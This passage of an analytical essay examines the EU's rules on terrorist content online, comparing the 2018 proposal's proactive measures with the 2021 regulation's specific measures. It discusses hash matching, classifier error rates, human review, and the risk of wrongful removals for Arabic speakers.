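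McNamee's prediction is much more convincing for referrals. Europol's power to send them comes from its own founding regulation, and national units rely on national law. Hosts' terms of service are private contracts, and hosts' liability for illegal material they know about comes from other legislation. These would all survive a judgment against the 2021 regulation. Some hosts might refuse referrals more often if they no longer had to fear an order under that law, but the flagging and removals could continue. McNamee went too far in suggesting that the law itself might remain "enforceable", since nobody can enforce a referral even now. Parliament's deletion has also made referrals harder to challenge through the regulation, because it has no article on them for a court to strike down.

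## Proactive measures and automated detection

Removal orders and referrals concern material an official has already found. Proactive measures would have made hosts search for terrorist content themselves, and most of McNamee's November 2018 article is about what that search could involve.

### Duties under the 2018 proposal

The European Commission's *Preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2018) contains the full draft law, which would have had every host take proactive measures "where appropriate" and in proportion to its risk. Having received no orders or referrals indicated a low risk, which meant many small forums could have complied without taking any measures.

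A single removal order would have changed this. Suppose the owner of the small forum in the earlier example deleted the recruitment video and nobody appealed against the order in time. The order would then become final, and the authority overseeing proactive measures would step in:

1. It would have to ask the owner to report within three months, and every year after that, on what the forum was doing to stop removed material from returning and to detect other terrorist content.
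2. If it considered these efforts insufficient, it could ask for additional measures and work out targets and a timetable with the owner.
3. If the two sides could not agree within three months, it could impose measures, taking into account the forum's finances and the effect on users' rights.

The owner could ask for a review at any time. States could penalise a host only for failing to report or for disobeying a decision that imposed measures.

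The Commission had considered a narrower duty, limited to stopping people from uploading removed content again. It concluded that this would achieve less than also requiring exposed hosts to detect new material. Detecting new material requires different tools from blocking repeat uploads.

McNamee wrote that states could depart from the ban on general monitoring in "unspecified circumstances", but recital 19 limited the exception to "certain specific, targeted measures" that were necessary for overriding public security reasons. The authority also first had to weigh these measures against fundamental rights. These limits weaken his claim that a state could require software to review all content.

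### Matching and classification

A matching tool checks whether an upload is a copy of something that people have already identified as terrorist content. It converts each image or video into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with a database of known items' hashes. Tech Against Terrorism Europe, a project that helps hosts comply with the law, explains that even a tiny alteration completely changes a cryptographic hash, the most secure kind. So someone could evade detection by trimming a second from a video. Companies tend to prefer perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two items look alike.

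Matching cannot detect new propaganda until somebody adds it to the database. It also doesn't account for the reason for an upload, so a lawful news report that includes footage from a Daesh video may produce a correct match. People FRA interviewed raised this problem for journalism and academic research. They also worried about accountability when companies share hashes, because one company's mistake can lead others to block the same item.

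A classifier can assess material that nobody has seen before. It learns patterns from training examples, then estimates whether a new item fits the same category. Its quality depends on those examples, which are scarcer in many African and Asian languages. According to FRA, text and speech carry the highest risk of false alarms, because classifiers have difficulty distinguishing a call to violence from sarcasm or a historical reference. A classifier that relies on the names of terrorist organisations may flag a post about the Taliban takeover of Afghanistan and miss propaganda that avoids the expected words.

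ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, studied detection for the Dutch government and also considered algorithms alone badly suited to interpreting the context of implicit extremist content. Better software can use more of the surrounding text, but the post may not show why the person shared it. That purpose matters legally because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another. In EDRi's October 2018 article, Naranjo and Fernández Pérez complained that the draft had dropped the Terrorism Directive's requirement of intention. They feared that hosts would automatically delete reporting, research and historical material as a result.

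### Prior authorisation of uploads

In the title of his article for EDRi, McNamee asked whether the law would mean "prior authorisation for all uploads". He distinguished between filtering uploads for known terrorist content and using algorithms to review all content during upload. He argued that in the second case, software would grant or deny permission to publish.

The technology supports part of this argument. To find copies of known material, a host has to compare every new image or video with the database, including those from users nobody suspects. If it does this before publication, whether each upload appears depends on the result. A host employee told FRA that tools already block re-uploads of the same or very similar content.

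The draft's reference to "preventing the re-upload" of removed content suggests a check before publication. For other terrorist content, the draft required hosts to detect it and remove it expeditiously, which they could do after it appeared. McNamee's prior authorisation argument is therefore strongest for matching, where the software makes fewer judgements of its own, and weaker for the classifiers used to find new material, which worried him more. An authority might still have imposed a classifier that blocked uploads, but the draft did not require one.

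McNamee added that if the software blocked an upload, the host might store personal data and make it available to the police. The draft required hosts to keep removed content and related data for six months, partly for criminal investigations, but this duty did not clearly cover uploads that a filter had stopped before publication. The draft also left national rules on police access in place.

McNamee did not discuss error rates or costs in the article. Naranjo and Fernández Pérez reported that the impact assessment acknowledged a "rich literature" on bias, error and discrimination in algorithmic decisions. They thought this counted against a law that promoted such tools. The Commission responded by requiring human review, particularly where an item needed more context. This is reasonable if the reviewers have the time and knowledge to correct the software's mistakes.

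The second omission they identified is harder to excuse. The impact assessment did not analyse the cost of setting up hash databases, even though the draft suggested using them. A small host could use an existing database, but would still have to connect it to its service and deal with the matches. The European Commission itself estimated that more than 90% of European hosts were small or medium-sized, and noted that such companies had limited capacity for advanced moderation tools.

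### Why a small error rate matters

Even a tool that classifies almost every upload correctly can be wrong about most of the items it flags. The following example is hypothetical and is not McNamee's. Suppose 100 of 10 million uploads are propaganda, and a tool catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It will flag 94 items correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in 12 will be right.

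The 94% comes from a UK Home Office claim in February 2018 about a tool for detecting Daesh videos. The Home Office gave a lower rate of wrong flags, 0.005%, which would halve the mistakes to about 500, still more than five for every correct flag. *Regulating terrorist content on social media*, a paper on automation and the rule of law, quotes Theresa May, then prime minister, as saying in January 2018 that terrorist content should ultimately be "removed automatically". At either error rate, automatic removal would delete far more lawful items than propaganda.

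Human review could prevent most of this damage. If a moderator spent two minutes on each of the 1,094 flagged items, the work would take about 36 hours, which is manageable for 10 million uploads. The example is therefore a much better argument against removal without review than against detection.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common propaganda is. If 10,000 of the 10 million items were propaganda, the same tool would flag 9,400 items correctly and still about 1,000 wrongly, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. This is a good reason to limit detection to services where terrorist content is a real problem.

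These percentages are from 2018 and are weak evidence of how accurate current tools are. FRA's 2026 report gives no numerical error rates for terrorist content. Its interviewees thought classifiers had improved considerably in recent years but that people still overestimated them. Experts from civil society and academia wanted companies to disclose how accurate their tools are and what data they train them on.

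### The case for automation

The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, supported automated detection, especially to stop known propaganda from reappearing. This was attractive because a platform that waited for officials and users to report content would miss most of what automated tools could find. Facebook removed 14.3 million items of terrorist content in the first nine months of 2018, and people outside the company had flagged only 41,000 of them, or about 0.3%. The UK's referral unit identified 300,000 items between 2010 and 2018, according to the European Commission's impact assessment.

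However, Facebook's total does not show how many removals were correct, and it depends on how the company searched. Facebook acted on 1.9 million items in the first quarter, so to reach that total it must have averaged about 6.2 million a quarter over the next two. New propaganda alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

Automation also spares moderators from watching the same execution video every time someone uploads it. Some critics of the law accepted that hosts needed such tools. The Strategist's *Serious flaws in EU plan to automate detection of terror material online* called some automated detection inevitable given the volume of uploads. It objected to making the uploader responsible for correcting mistakes, because a person fleeing a conflict may not notice a removal or have time to complain.

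### Specific measures in the 2021 regulation

The European Union replaced proactive measures with "specific measures" in the final law and changed who has to take them.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts with a duty to act | All hosts, where appropriate | Hosts that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content |
| Trigger for oversight | One final removal order | A decision based on objective factors, such as two or more final orders in 12 months |
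| Choice of measures | The host, then the authority if they cannot agree | The host, even if the authority finds its measures insufficient |
| Automated tools | The authority could impose them | No obligation to use them |
| General monitoring | Exception possible | No general obligation |

These changes answer McNamee's main objection to the text. Under the final law, the authority can tell the forum's owner that the forum's measures are inadequate, but it cannot order the owner to install a filter. The owner could hire a moderator, make it easier for users to report posts, or choose another measure. The measures must be effective, targeted, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

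If a host chooses technical measures, it must provide safeguards against wrongful removal, "in particular through human oversight and verification". The law does not require a person to check every item before removal. Under the law, an assessment must also determine the true purpose of material that may be journalism, art, research or education. Neither a hash match nor a list of suspicious words can establish that purpose.

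The authority in a host's home state decides whether the host is exposed to terrorist content. Two final removal orders are only an example of the evidence it can use. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, repeats that example in its *Decision Framework on Hosting Service Provider Exposure to Terrorist Content* (2025), which describes how it makes the decision. The number of orders a host has received before being designated has varied widely. According to FRA, Germany designated the music platform SoundCloud in 2023 after two removal orders. Ireland designated four large platforms in late 2024, by which time TikTok had received 191 orders, X 43, Facebook 33 and Instagram 23.

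Some of the officials and other experts FRA interviewed thought two orders was too low a threshold for large platforms, which are almost certain to host some terrorist content even with specialist staff. Requiring the orders to be final adds little protection as long as nobody challenges them in court.

### The remaining incentive to filter

A host that has received a designation must show that its measures reduce its exposure to terrorist content. A small forum might manage this with a few moderators, but a platform with millions of daily uploads will find it much harder without software, even if the law leaves the choice of measures to the host. Interviewees from all professional groups in FRA's study expected strong pressure to use automated tools, despite the tools' known limitations. Some thought the regulation effectively encouraged general monitoring, because hosts might be unable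 to achieve the expected results any other way.

The Council of Europe guidance note argues more broadly that hosts will inevitably remove material in the "grey zone" between clearly legal and clearly illegal, because they fear liability and have little motivation to defend users' posts. It tells states to avoid rules that encourage disproportionate restrictions, and warns that large companies can buy or develop filters more easily than smaller competitors. It acknowledges that empirical data on over-removal is scarce because companies disclose so little, but considers the examples too numerous to dismiss.

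Some officials who spoke to FRA disagreed, because they expected hosts to avoid excessive removals when their business depends on what users post. That is plausible for popular content, but a platform loses little money if it deletes one refugee's post about Syria. This incentive may therefore give the least protection to the users whose posts are hardest to assess.

The evidence does not show how much filtering the regulation itself has caused. Most of the officials and company staff in the study had no practical experience of specific measures and described what they expected to happen. The German regulator considered SoundCloud's measures appropriate, but this is one case. Large companies had also adopted automated tools before the law applied, as Facebook's 2018 figures show, and other laws also encourage automation. According to FRA, platforms reported more than 10 billion moderation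 measures under the Digital Services Act in the first half of 2025, across all types of content, and more than half were fully automated.

Some evidence suggests indirect pressure on hosts. Interviewees experienced in content moderation recalled that major hosts increased their efforts when the Commission proposed the law, apparently hoping to make it unnecessary. Some officials said that changing how hosts moderate was one of the law's underlying aims. The ban on compulsory filters does not stop this pressure, because hosts can respond to it before any authority designates them.

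### Human review and unequal errors

Human oversight is the law's main protection against mistakes by software, but FRA found that it can be superficial. Large companies usually send items flagged by an authority to specialists, but a frontline moderator often has only 10 to 20 seconds to decide on an item flagged by the company's own software. Moderators at outsourcing firms may also have limits on how many cases they can pass to more experienced colleagues. Such a quick review may be enough for an obvious execution video, but not for a political argument in an unfamiliar dialect. During events such as protests, some companies remove everything their tools flag and review it afterwards, which can take 24 hours.

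FRA found that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal. The same word can have different meanings in different Arabic dialects, and the official lists of terrorist organisations that hosts use consist mostly of jihadist groups. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta mistakenly put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because it resembled the name of a listed organisation. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. An independent review for the company also found that Meta's classifiers appeared to make more errors in Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta enforced its rules less strictly against content in Hebrew.

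These errors happened a year before the regulation applied, so they show how moderation systems can fail but not what effect the regulation has had. The same systems can also miss dangerous material. Interviewees thought hosts paid too little attention to right-wing terrorist content, so moderating one group more heavily does not necessarily improve protection overall.

Hosts must have a procedure for users to complain about removals that result from specific measures. Some hosts let the same person or software that made the decision review the complaint, according to FRA's interviewees. Others automatically close a complaint if staff have not handled it within a set period, such as 48 hours. If the host has blocked the whole account, the user may find it difficult to complain at all.

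Authorities are supposed to assess whether a host's measures respect fundamental rights, but some officials doubted that they had the training, and others said their national law did not give them this task. Company reports are of limited help because many combine terrorist content with broader categories and do not separate results by language. The Council of Europe note proposes independent review of random samples of removed and retained items, against agreed limits for errors. Hosts could do this without publishing details that would help people evade their filters. The results would show how often automated tools make mistakes in practice, and whether speakers of some languages are more likely to lose lawful posts.
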